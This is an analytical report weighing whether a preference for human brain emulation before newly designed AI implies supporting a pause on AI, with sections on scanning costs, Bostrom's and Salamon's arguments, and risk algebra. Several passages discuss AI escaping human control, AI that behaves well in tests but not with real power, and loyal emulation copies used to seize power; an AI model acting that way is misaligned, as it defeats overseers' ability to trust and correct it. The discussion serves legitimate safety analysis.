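# Does preferring brain emulation first commit one to slowing newly designed AI?

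## Background: brain emulation, designed AI and the argument for a pause

Nobody has yet built a whole brain emulation. The plan is to scan one person's brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model, and run the model, which should then think and behave as that person would. Engineers design today's AI systems and train them from scratch, without copying any individual's brain. Either route could one day lead to minds more capable than any living human.

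Some people think it would be better if working human emulations existed before designed AI surpasses humans, either because they think this order is safer or because they want humanity's successors to have begun as humans. This report calls their view emulation-first. Since emulation looks decades away and designed AI much closer, the view seems to commit them to holding designed AI back until emulation is ready. Whether someone can keep the preference but reject that policy depends on further claims about technology, politics and ethics, and people who share the preference can disagree about any of them.

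### How an emulation would work

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the technical roadmap that most later work starts from. It divides the task into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and running that model on a powerful enough computer.

The scanning would very probably destroy the brain. As Bostrom described it in The Conversation in 2014, technicians freeze or vitrify the brain, cut it into thin slices and pass them under an array of microscopes, and image-recognition software then extracts a three-dimensional map of the connections. The slices have to be thin because the parts that matter are tiny. Experts at the workshop behind the roadmap mostly thought that a scan would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. There is also a lot to scan, since a human brain has 86 billion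 neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, by Binder's count in the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*.

Emulating a brain requires both a map of its connections and the rules by which its neurons compute and change. Binder calls the task of working out these rules functionalization. Neuroscientists understand fairly well the rules that act within milliseconds, such as how a neuron fires in response to its inputs. They know much less about how synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, or how they grow and are pruned over days and weeks. A model with only the fast rules might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form new memories. The usual cautionary example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists have had its wiring diagram for about four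 decades, but nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of it.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a computer would need to perform about 10^18 operations per second to emulate a human brain if the model treats each neuron as a simple unit that fires or stays silent, and about 10^22 if it also tracks the electrical state of some ten thousand compartments in every cell. The emulation would also need a simulated body and surroundings, but they expected these to add little to the computation required.

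Brain emulation does not require a theory of how the brain produces thought. In *The Age of Em*, an economist's study of a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) compares the method to porting software. A programmer who gets a new machine to emulate the old machine's basic instructions can run the old programs without rewriting them. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesised that a complete database of the brain's parts, together with the local rules that update them, should be enough, although researchers would need some understanding of function to know which data to collect. The hypothesis depends on what they called scale separation, the existence of a level of detail, coarser than single atoms, below which a modeller can safely ignore the finer workings. If the brain has no such level, they wrote, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

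### What makes a model an emulation

A program can sound like a person without being an emulation of that person. Sandberg and Bostrom made the distinction precise. Suppose a system has an internal state x, which changes in response to inputs I by a rule f, and which gives rise to outputs O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a closely matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the outputs match because the inner workings do. This definition is too strict for models of brains, because brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, which would make tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original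 diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) kept this distinction and illustrated it with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

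Emulation can also succeed to different degrees. On the roadmap's scale, a "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning but does not reproduce any particular person. An "individual" emulation also keeps most of the memories and skills of the scanned brain, which is the minimum for a copy of a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom listed further achievements: filling the person's social role, having the same kind of conscious experience, and being a continuation of the same person. They left these aside as poorly understood and hard to test.

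### Designed AI and neuromorphic AI

Designed AI, called de novo AI in much of the literature, starts from algorithms. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) names computer hardware and AI research as its two main inputs and argues that enough of both would produce it. Today's large models are designed AI. Their makers set up a network with a huge number of adjustable values and train it on text and tasks until it performs well. Much of that text comes from people, but the network is not a map of anyone's neurons. A model trained on a person's diary is therefore also designed AI, even if it imitates the diarist well.

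Neuromorphic AI lies between the other two. It borrows the brain's working principles without copying any particular person. In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom mentioned some known principles, such as reinforcement learning and processing perception in a hierarchy of stages, and suggested that a few more discoveries might let someone build a working intelligence from them. The categories overlap a little. Engineers took the idea of a neural network from biology, and Eth places a model of a generic human brain between neuromorphic AI and emulation.

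In practice, neuromorphic AI requires more conceptual understanding of how the brain works, while emulation requires more knowledge of the brain's details. A laboratory trying to build an emulation may learn useful concepts long before it has all the details, and Bostrom expected emulation research to spill over into neuromorphic AI for roughly this reason. He and Eth both regard that as a bad outcome. A neuromorphic system would be hard to understand and steer because it would share much of the brain's messiness, and it would not reliably share human values.

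### How the question of order arose

The neuroscientist Randal Koene, in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), recalls coining the term "whole brain emulation" in early 2000 on a mailing list about mind uploading. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap came out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, which dealt with feasibility and deliberately avoided ethics and social consequences. The roadmap discusses AI mostly as a complication for forecasting. Sandberg and Bostrom noted the risk that AI might overtake emulation, but they thought emulation had the better-defined goal, since AI had no clear measure of how far away success was. Their rough conclusion was that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrical-level models turned out to be detailed enough.

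By then, others were asking which technology should come first. Salamon's abstract for *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* describes an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit. The vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI, which is AI that matches humans across cognitive work. The participants had chosen to attend such a workshop, so the poll is little more than evidence that the view existed.

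Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman discussed the question in a talk at the AGI-11 conference in 2011. Both worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and released the video and transcript (MIRI 2014). In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon said that the current world is not stable, and that a world with emulations would not be stable either, because emulated researchers could design AGI themselves, and faster. She listed the stable end points as totalitarianism, human extinction, and an intelligence explosion that people either control or fail to control. She thought a period with emulations would probably improve the odds of a good ending.

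Salamon was unsure whether anyone could make emulation come first, calling this "the part that I'm most uncertain about". Emulation depends mainly on hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. Hardware is hard to influence, and engineers can automate imaging. Computational neuroscience looked like the probable bottleneck, and more research funding might help there. But all three inputs also speed up brain-like AI, and Salamon did not claim to know which technology would gain more from efforts to advance these inputs.

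Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave this difficulty a name, technology coupling: work on one technology tends to bring another along with it. A push for emulation might yield neuromorphic AI instead. And if the push did succeed, the world would still face a second transition, when designed AI far more capable than humans arrives among the emulations. A reading group's notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 27*, summarise his verdict: emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but the effect on total risk is unclear once the second is added in. The case for promoting emulation is stronger, on Bostrom's account, for someone who

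- is pessimistic about humans solving the problem of controlling superintelligence,
- worries less about neuromorphic AI, about a second transition, and about a world with many competing powers,
- expects emulation and AI to arrive at close to the same time,
- and would like superintelligence to come neither very early nor very late.

Eth, who read Bostrom as leaning towards designed AI first, argued three years later for emulation first. Eth thought that emulations thinking faster than biological humans would have a better chance of getting designed AI right. Eth wanted to speed up emulation, provided this didn't speed up neuromorphic AI even more.

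Writers in this literature nearly always looked to research on emulation itself as the way to influence which technology came first. That made sense given the forecasts of the time. In 2014 Bostrom cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, and the roadmap had pointed to roughly the same period for emulation. Because the forecasts were so close, a modest shift in funding might have decided the order.

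### The argument for a pause

Brain emulation and newly designed AI no longer look likely to arrive at about the same time. In December 2026 the strongest AI models work as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Binder expects AGI within 20 years, probably within 5 to 10, and expects no human emulation by then. The more hopeful forecast in the Allen Institute's *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) is that human emulation might happen "in our lifetime".

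With a gap of that size, attention shifts from speeding up emulation to slowing down designed AI. A pause here means an enforced halt or ceiling on the development of more capable designed AI, for a set or open period. One way to impose it is a compute limit, a legal cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run AI. Binder makes the link between emulation and a pause explicit in a memo assessing whether money for emulation research is well spent. Binder finds that most of the value lies in a narrow scenario in which emulations greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe and a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature, and thinks both conditions are unlikely.

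Someone who wants emulation first might conclude that they should campaign for the moratorium. The full argument has seven premises.

1. It would be better if working human emulations existed before designed AI surpasses humans. Anyone who denies this does not hold the emulation-first view, and the argument has no grip on them.
2. In an unimpeded race, with no policy that slows designed AI, designed AI gets there first. If this is false, emulation may win without a pause.
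3. No other route secures what people want from emulation-first. If one does, they can take that route and leave designed AI alone.
4. Lawmakers can frame a pause that stops designed AI and spares emulation. If they cannot, the pause holds up the very technology it was supposed to make room for.
5. The pause costs less than emulation-first is worth. If it costs more, a person can want emulation first and still sensibly refuse the price.
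6. Governments can agree on the pause and keep it until emulation is ready. If they cannot, support for it may be wasted, or may do harm when the pause breaks down.
7. Whoever prefers an end must support the means necessary to it. Without this, someone could accept everything else on the list and still owe the policy nothing.

It follows that whoever prefers emulation first must support a pause on designed AI.

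Few people will be certain of every premise, and modest doubts add up. Suppose someone prefers emulation first, accepts the principle about ends and means, and gives each of the five remaining premises an 80 per cent chance. If the premises were independent, the chance that all five hold would be only about one in three. But they are not independent, and some become less likely as others become more likely. The further off emulation is, the more certain it is that designed AI would arrive first without a pause, but the longer a pause would have to last, which would sacrifice more and make the pause harder to maintain.

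## What people want when they want emulation first

The argument for a pause assumes it would be better to have working human emulations before designed AI surpasses humans. People can agree with that and still want different things. Some care about the order itself. Others care about who ends up in charge, and wouldn't mind designed AI arriving first if minds that began as human still held power afterwards. Still others want emulations in order to make designed AI safe.

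To tell these preferences apart, suppose a company builds AGI in 2029, the AGI stays under human direction, and people use it to produce the first human emulations in 2031. Binder thinks even superintelligent AI would probably need more than a year to do this, so the dates are not absurd.

### Wanting the order

Someone who wants emulation to come first for its own sake doesn't get what they want in this case, because AGI came first and nothing that happens after 2029 can change that. The same is true if they only want emulations to arrive before AI surpasses humans, because an AI that finishes in two years a project that neuroscientists expect to take decades has already surpassed humans at research.

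It is harder to say what would satisfy the preference. Many forecasts of human emulation concern a model that runs for a few seconds and cannot form memories. If a laboratory first ran such a model the day before AGI arrived, emulation would have come first, but hardly anyone who wants emulation first would be satisfied. Presumably they want at least a copy of a particular person that can go on learning, and they want it early enough to make a difference. How early depends on what the emulations are for. Emulation could also come first in a world that goes terribly, for example if emulations arrive in 2050 and an uncontrollable AI kills everyone in 2051.

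Probably few people want emulation to come first for its own sake. A more typical reason is safety. The nonprofit Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) describes an interest in changing the order in which technologies arrive, in the hope that software minds with human goals would lessen the risk from AGI that lacks such goals.

### Wanting human-derived successors

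People with the succession preference care about who holds the future, and about arrival dates only so far as they affect that. Michael Andregg, of the brain-emulation company Eon Systems, has a similar preference. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Andregg assumes that superintelligence is coming and asks what form it will take and who will get to participate. Andregg hopes for uploads (emulations) that can keep up with AI and still have the values, memories and relationships of the people they came from. This does not require the uploads to exist before newly designed AI.

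Not everyone cares about human descent. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system). Torres, a critic of such views, reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took this to mean that digital minds should replace humanity. Someone who would welcome such a replacement has no succession preference, but might still want emulations for safety. The blogger Scott Alexander takes nearly the opposite attitude, writing in *Should The Future Be Human?* that some concern would remain even if the AIs proved to be conscious individuals who cared about art and philosophy.

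The 2029 case can satisfy the succession preference, because people direct the AGI throughout and can later become emulations if they choose. But it might not, because the emulations of 2031 would share the world with AI that did most things better and more cheaply. Binder estimates that an hour of an emulation's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of the same person's work. Alexander's discussion of people who merge with AI suggests that emulations might end up with little to contribute. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess engine could beat an engine alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects that the period in which merging with AI would help will be over by the time anyone can do it.

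The same is probably true of emulations. If so, human-derived minds could keep control of the future only if designed AI kept taking direction from them, because they could not outcompete it. The preference would not be satisfied if AI escaped that direction or if people gradually handed over the decisions.

Getting emulations first would not guarantee success. Designed AI might overtake them ten years later, or competition among the emulations might cause the harm. Salamon warned that if engineers can separate job skills from the rest of a personality, competition could strip out the values people had hoped to preserve. Emulations might also have no experiences. A Scientific American guest blogger, reviewing Hanson's *The Age of Em* in *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, called this the biggest risk, since unconscious uploads might replace conscious people. The blogger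 saw some reason to think uploads would be conscious, but considered the science far from settled.

People who want a human future also disagree about what counts as one. The same blogger expected uploads to find a way to take all the income of biological humans, who would then die out unless the uploads chose to support them. That outcome might be acceptable to someone who regards emulations as humanity's heirs, but not to someone who wants humans with bodies to continue. Torres asserts that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by digital minds of any kind. That figure is rhetorical and doesn't come from a poll, but many people who say they want the future to be human surely do not have emulations in mind.

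### Wanting emulations to make AI safe

People who prefer emulation first for safety want trustworthy people to be copied and run quickly so that they can do the research and supervision needed to make designed AI safe. The report on Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) presents emulation as a possible source of software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Their plan works only if the emulations are trustworthy, fast and cheap enough to contribute much, and at work before dangerous AI systems arrive.

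In the 2029 case, people have already kept AGI under their direction for two years when the first emulation starts running in 2031. Someone who wanted emulations only to prevent a loss of control has got what they wanted without them. But if the AGI of 2029 is only about as capable as a person, superintelligence still lies ahead, and the emulations might help people with the harder task of controlling it. Someone with this preference therefore needs emulations to arrive before the first AI that humans could not manage alone, which may come well after AGI.

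### The case from known values, lead time and coordination

Salamon and Shulman gave the fullest early argument that emulations would help, starting with values. Salamon argued that most ways of rearranging the world on a large scale would kill people, and that artificial minds could have a much wider range of goals than animals do. A designer would therefore have to find one of the few sets of goals that are safe for people. An emulation starts close to such goals because it is a copy of someone who already cares about people. Salamon acknowledged that this was not wholly reassuring, and showed a picture of marching soldiers at that point in the talk.

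Fast emulations could also give a leading project more time to think about safety. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. Salamon said that if a project with a similar lead had emulations that ran a thousand times faster than a biological brain, it would have four thousand years to think about safety. Bostrom later gave a more extreme example, in which a six-month lead and a speed-up of 100,000 yield fifty thousand years.

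By Binder's figures, both examples look far too generous. A detailed brain model has to update all its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and the chips have to synchronise before each new step. At a hundred times human speed, each step would have to finish in a microsecond, about as long as a signal takes to travel between chips and back. Binder thinks an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed with current connections between chips. At that speed, a four-year lead gives twenty years of work, and a six-month lead gives two and a half. A project could still run several copies at once, but each would occupy something like 20,000 top-end AI chips. Better hardware or simpler brain models may relax these limits by the time anyone can build an emulation. Still, the lead-time argument is only as impressive as it first sounds if emulations run at thousandfold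 speeds, and nobody has shown how to reach them.

Salamon also argued that faster computers normally make dangerous AI easier to build without speeding up human overseers. Emulated overseers would speed up along with the computers, so they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. This would hold even if emulations were slower.

The rest of the argument is about coordination. Developers in a race have a reason to give up safety for speed. Salamon thought people could prepare more of the safety measures before emulation arrived, because emulations would behave more or less like humans. Emulations might also take a longer view than biological humans, since they would not have to die of old age and would already have lived through one radical technological change.

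Shulman took the point about coordination further in a paper on what he called superorganisms, groups of emulations copied from one original. Their makers could test a copy exhaustively, stage situations to see how it behaved, and monitor its software as it acted. The usual worry is that copies grow apart as their experiences differ, but Shulman suggested that members could consent to be deleted after a limited time, before their values drifted. Any number of copies could then share the same stable motives and cooperate without a law forcing them to. This would be very useful for a group doing safety research and just as useful for one trying to seize power, a possibility Salamon also mentioned.

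### Bostrom's three supposed benefits

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raised doubts about three advantages that people claim for emulation: that humans would understand its abilities better, that it would inherit human motives, and that it would lead to a slower takeoff, meaning a slower climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Bostrom granted that people have long experience of what human minds can and cannot do. But that experience is of unmodified minds, so it gives little guidance on how a mind will respond when engineers alter it to make it more capable. Careful programmers, by contrast, might design an AI to stay predictable as it is made more capable. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might contribute to AI safety, adds that humans may not be able to reason about a simulation that thinks much faster than they do. But Bostrom was comparing emulation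 with an AI that competent people had built with safety in mind. Developers train today's large models without specifying most of their inner workings, so his doubt counts for less against emulation now than it did in 2014.

Bostrom pointed out that capturing a person's values might require a very accurate emulation. According to the notes in *Superintelligence 27*, it might require more accuracy than making an emulation that can do useful work. A company could therefore have a commercial product before its emulations were trustworthy. Even a perfect copy of a human could be selfish and cruel, and someone chosen for exceptional virtue might behave differently after waking up in a computer with greatly enhanced intelligence and a chance to take over the world. Bostrom conceded that an emulation would be more likely to have human-like goals than an AI that cared only about making paperclips,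 though how reassuring that is depends on one's view of human nature.

Bostrom was unsure why takeoff should be slower with emulation. Emulations use computing power inefficiently, so there might be less spare hardware for them to spread onto once the first one works. They might also gain only in speed and numbers, whereas a designed AI could become better in kind. The notes in *Superintelligence 27* suggest, however, that progress in emulation might be unusually abrupt. A slower takeoff would give people more time to keep control, but it would also make several rival powers more likely to emerge, and Bostrom doubted that this would be good. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* lists under slower takeoff a benefit that Bostrom treated separately. Emulation needs large, visible investments in scanning and recording equipment, so the world should see it coming. That claim seems stronger, but it concerns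 how much warning people get before the first emulation, not how fast things move afterwards.

These doubts show that emulation is not safe, but it could still be safer than the alternative. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that emulations need only be safer than other routes to AGI to improve on the present situation. A selfish human copy would be worse than a kind one but might still be better than an AI with goals that no human shares.

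### The second transition

A world that gets emulations first still faces a second transition, to designed AI, which Bostrom expected to be the more powerful technology in the end. There may be only one dangerous transition if designed AI comes first.

A little algebra shows how much emulations would have to help. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if designed AI comes first. Let *e* be the chance that the arrival of emulations causes a catastrophe, and let *b* be the chance that designed AI causes one later, in a world that already has emulations. Emulation first is the safer order only if

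e + (1 − e)b < a, or equivalently b < (a − e)/(1 − e).

Suppose that *a* is 20 per cent and *e* is 5 per cent. Then *b* has to be below about 16 per cent, so the emulations need to remove about a fifth of the risk from designed AI. If *e* is 15 per cent instead, *b* has to be below about 6 per cent, and the emulations need to remove more than two thirds of that risk. If *e* is at least as large as *a*, nothing the emulations do later can make up for the danger of creating them. But if *a* is 50 per cent and *e* is 5 per cent, even a small reduction in the risk from designed AI is enough. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why, for Bostrom, so much depended on how pessimistic one is about humans controlling designed AI.

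Bostrom expected emulation to bring some improvement. Emulations would be fast and numerous, which would narrow the gap between designed AI and the people trying to control it, although he thought the gap could still be wide. It would narrow further if the emulations were copies of exceptionally able people. The leading project might also use its head start to work on safety undisturbed. But he could not tell whether the total risk would be lower, even leaving out the danger of neuromorphic AI.

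How much the second transition matters depends on why someone wants emulation first. Someone who only wants emulation to come first already has that by then. Someone who wants human-derived successors could lose everything they had gained in the second transition. For someone who wants emulations for safety, getting through that transition is the whole purpose.

### Are emulations more trustworthy than AI?

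In a 2026 memo, Binder argues that emulations would not be a good choice for this work even if they were available, partly because they might not be accurate enough. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. If changes that small matter, an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble the original person after years on some drug, coherent and recognisable but with a different personality. Binder thinks it quite possible that a first attempt would produce someone who was, in effect, drunk or insane.

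Binder also doubts that a perfect emulation would deserve more trust than an AI. Researchers can see much more of what goes on inside a large language model than inside a person, and they will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing AI. Humans are not obviously trustworthy, and an emulation would face circumstances that no human has faced. Binder doesn't think it would help to start with a faithful emulation and gradually make it smarter, either. Minor changes to brain chemistry alter personality, and making someone far more intelligent would be a much larger change. Its effects would probably be harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI with a known architecture.

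The claim about accuracy seems stronger, because it gives a specific way for emulations to go wrong and concerns the slow processes of learning that neuroscientists understand least. The claim about visibility is more doubtful. Once a brain is running as software, its operators can read every simulated neuron, and Shulman relied on this when he proposed checking the loyalty of copies. Researchers have more practice with language models, but they might catch up if they had emulations to practise on. Much also depends on how well AI testing works. If developers can train an AI to behave well in tests without knowing how it will behave when it has real power, then their work on aligning it is less valuable than Binder supposes. The same problem affects a human copy, but people have some idea of what to expect from a human.

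A more modest proposal is to study an emulation to learn what humans value and use the findings to align designed AI. Binder thinks this is unnecessary because language models have absorbed much about human values from human writing. Researchers can also interview living people, which does not require destroying their brains as emulation would. This is a good reply to anyone who wants information about values, but a weaker one to someone who worries that an AI might have that information and still not act on it.

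### How people might treat the copies

Binder's memo leaves out the moral status of emulations. If an emulation is conscious, whoever controls the computer has extraordinary power over it. A cruel owner could make thousands of copies of one person and torment them all. Salamon mentioned saving a copy of yourself at a moment of peak productivity and going back to it whenever you start to feel different. She noted that a Big Brother could use the same method to keep people's goals fixed.

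This is especially awkward for people who want emulation first for safety reasons, because the methods that would make emulations most reliable also look most like abuse. Repeated testing from the same saved state, staged situations and scheduled deletion would all help to keep a group of copies loyal. Shulman's copies consent to deletion, but a copy that agreed at the start may have changed its mind by the end. Salamon accepted that moral objections might rule out such tightly controlled systems, and thought that emulations would have some advantages even without that control. But if makers treat an emulation decently, and let it refuse tests and go on living, they can check its values less well.

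The question of how to treat emulations arises before anyone emulates a human. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considered the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposed a principle of analogy for judging how to treat them. Andregg is similarly cautious about Eon's simulated fly and says that anyone who builds this technology has to care about the beings they create.

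None of this clearly favours designed AI. Bostrom observed that people would more readily recognise the moral status of a human emulation than that of an alien mind, so programmers might mistreat designed AIs without noticing. A person who worries about suffering digital minds may want neither technology to arrive soon. For a person who wants human-derived successors, the danger is that a few owners could copy, reset and delete all the emulations, which would leave the owners in control of the future instead of the emulations.

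### Strong and weak preferences, values and forecasts

People who want emulation first can want it to very different degrees. One person would prefer it if all else were equal, but would drop the idea if it delayed a cure for cancer by a year. Another would accept decades of delay, or a noticeably higher risk of catastrophe, to keep human-derived minds in control of the future. Both would agree with the first premise of the argument for a pause. Knowing how much someone would give up for emulation is more informative than knowing that they rank it first, because a pause would require them to give up a great deal.

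The succession preference rests mainly on values rather than forecasts. Someone who thinks humanity's heirs should have begun as humans need not change their mind on learning that designed AI is safe, or even that it is wise and happy. Some facts would still matter to them. For example, most people who hold this preference would probably give it up if there were strong evidence that emulations are not conscious.

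The safety preference rests on a forecast that the future is less likely to go badly if emulations come first. In the terms used above, *b* would have to be small enough to make up for *e*. If designed AI proves safer than people feared, *a* falls and the case for emulation first weakens. Someone who put *a* at 30 per cent some years ago and *e* at 5 per cent had good reason to hope for emulations. If the same person now puts *a* at 4 per cent and leaves *e* at 5, they should prefer designed AI to come first. Their preference has changed because their forecast did, while their values stayed the same. They could come to prefer emulation first again if AI systems began to escape control.

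Many people probably have a mixture of reasons and may not know how much each one matters to them. One way to find out is to imagine that designed AI turns out to be completely safe, and ask whether they would still be sorry it came first. Anyone who would be sorry wants more than safety, whatever reasons they usually give.

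## Whether emulation would lose an unimpeded race

People who want emulation first, for whatever reason, need a pause only if emulation would lose without one. Binder expects it to lose, and thinks nearly everyone who has compared the two timelines agrees. A human emulation requires several very large projects. Nobody has seriously started on some of them, and most have to succeed before the next can begin.

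### Scanning a brain and tracing its wiring

Binder estimates that a scan of a human brain has to cover about 1.2 million cubic millimetres and show details about 15 nanometres across to pick out individual synapses. Electron microscopes have more than enough resolution, but they are slow. Twenty of them would need about four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost something like $100 billion.

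Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to about twenty times its width, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses. They can also stain particular proteins to identify a synapse's receptors, which electron microscopes mostly cannot show. Imaging a human brain with the best current version of this method would take about 900,000 scope-years. Much faster light microscopes already exist, but their images are not sharp enough to trace every neuron. Binder calculates that combining their speed with the best tissue preparation would cut the total to about 16,000 scope-years and the cost to about $4 billion. Finishing in a year would then require 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 people to process the tissue. Including the workers who build the microscopes, the project would employ 1,500 to 4,000 people at its peak, about as many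 as one large factory.

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026), who led the work on the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, extrapolates from the mouse and gets a much higher figure of about $100 billion for the first human wiring diagram and tens of billions for each one after that. Schons assumes today's prices for microscopes and storage, whereas Binder's $4 billion depends on a combination of techniques that nobody has yet made work.

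Software then has to trace each neuron through the images, and people have to correct its mistakes. When experts checked a cubic millimetre of human cortex, they spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron. At that rate, Binder notes, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours. Google Research has since released a tracing tool, PATHFINDER, that cuts the human work by a factor of about 80. If it did equally well on a human brain, almost 4 billion hours would remain, which is a year's work for nearly two million people. The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins. According to Schons, many experts expect software to take over nearly all the correction soon.

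Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 for recent zebrafish work, a factor of 165 in four decades. Mammalian neurons are larger and cost more. Mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would require a price of about one cent per neuron, a further drop by a factor of 10,000. The images would also fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, although the best compression could reduce that to about 20 exabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues still see no fundamental limit here, because technicians can take as long as they need to image dead tissue.

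### Finding the rules

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect and roughly how many synapses join them, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily each neuron fires. Modellers normally set these values by recording from living brains, which is much harder than scanning dead ones.

The best optical recordings sample about a million mouse neurons roughly 20 times a second. Sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take 17 trillion readings a second, nearly a million times as many. Light does not reach deep into a large brain, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that nobody will record from every neuron in a mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. They propose studying small animals, in which researchers can measure both wiring and activity, to learn how activity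 follows from wiring. Modellers could then work out the activity of a human brain from its structure and molecules. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

The slow rules, by which a brain learns and remembers, are even harder to work out. Researchers would like to watch the same synapses change over hours or days in an intact brain, but the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail work only on dead tissue. Binder suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in known ways, and chemically preserving and examining each one after a set time. Each measurement would capture a single moment and cost $30 to $100. A million would cost about $100 million, much less than Binder's estimate for scanning the brain, but a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, which is more than that estimate.

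Nobody knows whether emulation needs closer to a million measurements or a hundred million. The human brain has somewhere between a hundred and a thousand types of neuron, and nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one. A million measurements might be enough if each type follows its own rules whatever its neighbours are doing, but if context matters a great deal, even a hundred million might be too few. Binder thinks most differences between people lie in their wiring, so scientists might need to do most of this work only once.

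A project would also have to test its methods on animals before it scanned a person. The scan destroys the brain, so if researchers later find that they failed to stain an important molecule, they cannot scan that brain again. Binder would want at least one complete mouse emulation first, and plausibly many. But Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed way to judge whether an emulation is accurate. A proper test of slow learning might have to run for months.

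### What researchers have built so far

The table compares existing wiring diagrams with the recordings and the models that run. The figures come mainly from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons, with newer results for the fly.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Best recordings of single neurons | What models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, for several worms | About half, in worms held still | Crawl towards a chemical, without learning |
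| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, including the nerve cord | Tens of thousands | Feed, groom and find smells |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned; correction unfinished in 2025 | About 80 per cent of the brain, too slowly to catch every spike | Reproduce single reflexes |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain | About a million | Imitate parts of the cortex |
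| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Small patches, in patients | Run at 1/120 of real speed with guessed wiring |

Sceptics often cite the failure to emulate the worm. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record from. It twists as it crawls, and its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, so the software loses track of the neurons. Researchers have recorded fewer than a third of a moving worm's neurons. The reply is fair, since for decades nobody had the data that a good model needs. But some of the data researchers now have are discouraging. One team activated neurons one at a time and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

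In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of the complete brain and nerve cord of a male fly, made by the research institute HHMI Janelia with Google and others. The map has about 166,700 neurons, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). Within days, hobbyists were posting videos of the fly brain playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

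In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) reports that the Beat Saber fly had trained on a single track, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, the programmer had trained a flexible controller on top of the wiring, and the controller produced the behavior. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

Andregg's company, Eon Systems, had made that claim in March, with a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself, and eats. Its own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something much more modest. The brain model comes from earlier academic work and gives every neuron the same simple properties. A handful of its neurons steer the body, and the engineers chose by hand how strongly each one does so. Separate controllers that had learned to imitate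 real flies move the legs. The fly's vision has almost no effect on its behaviour, and the model largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones.

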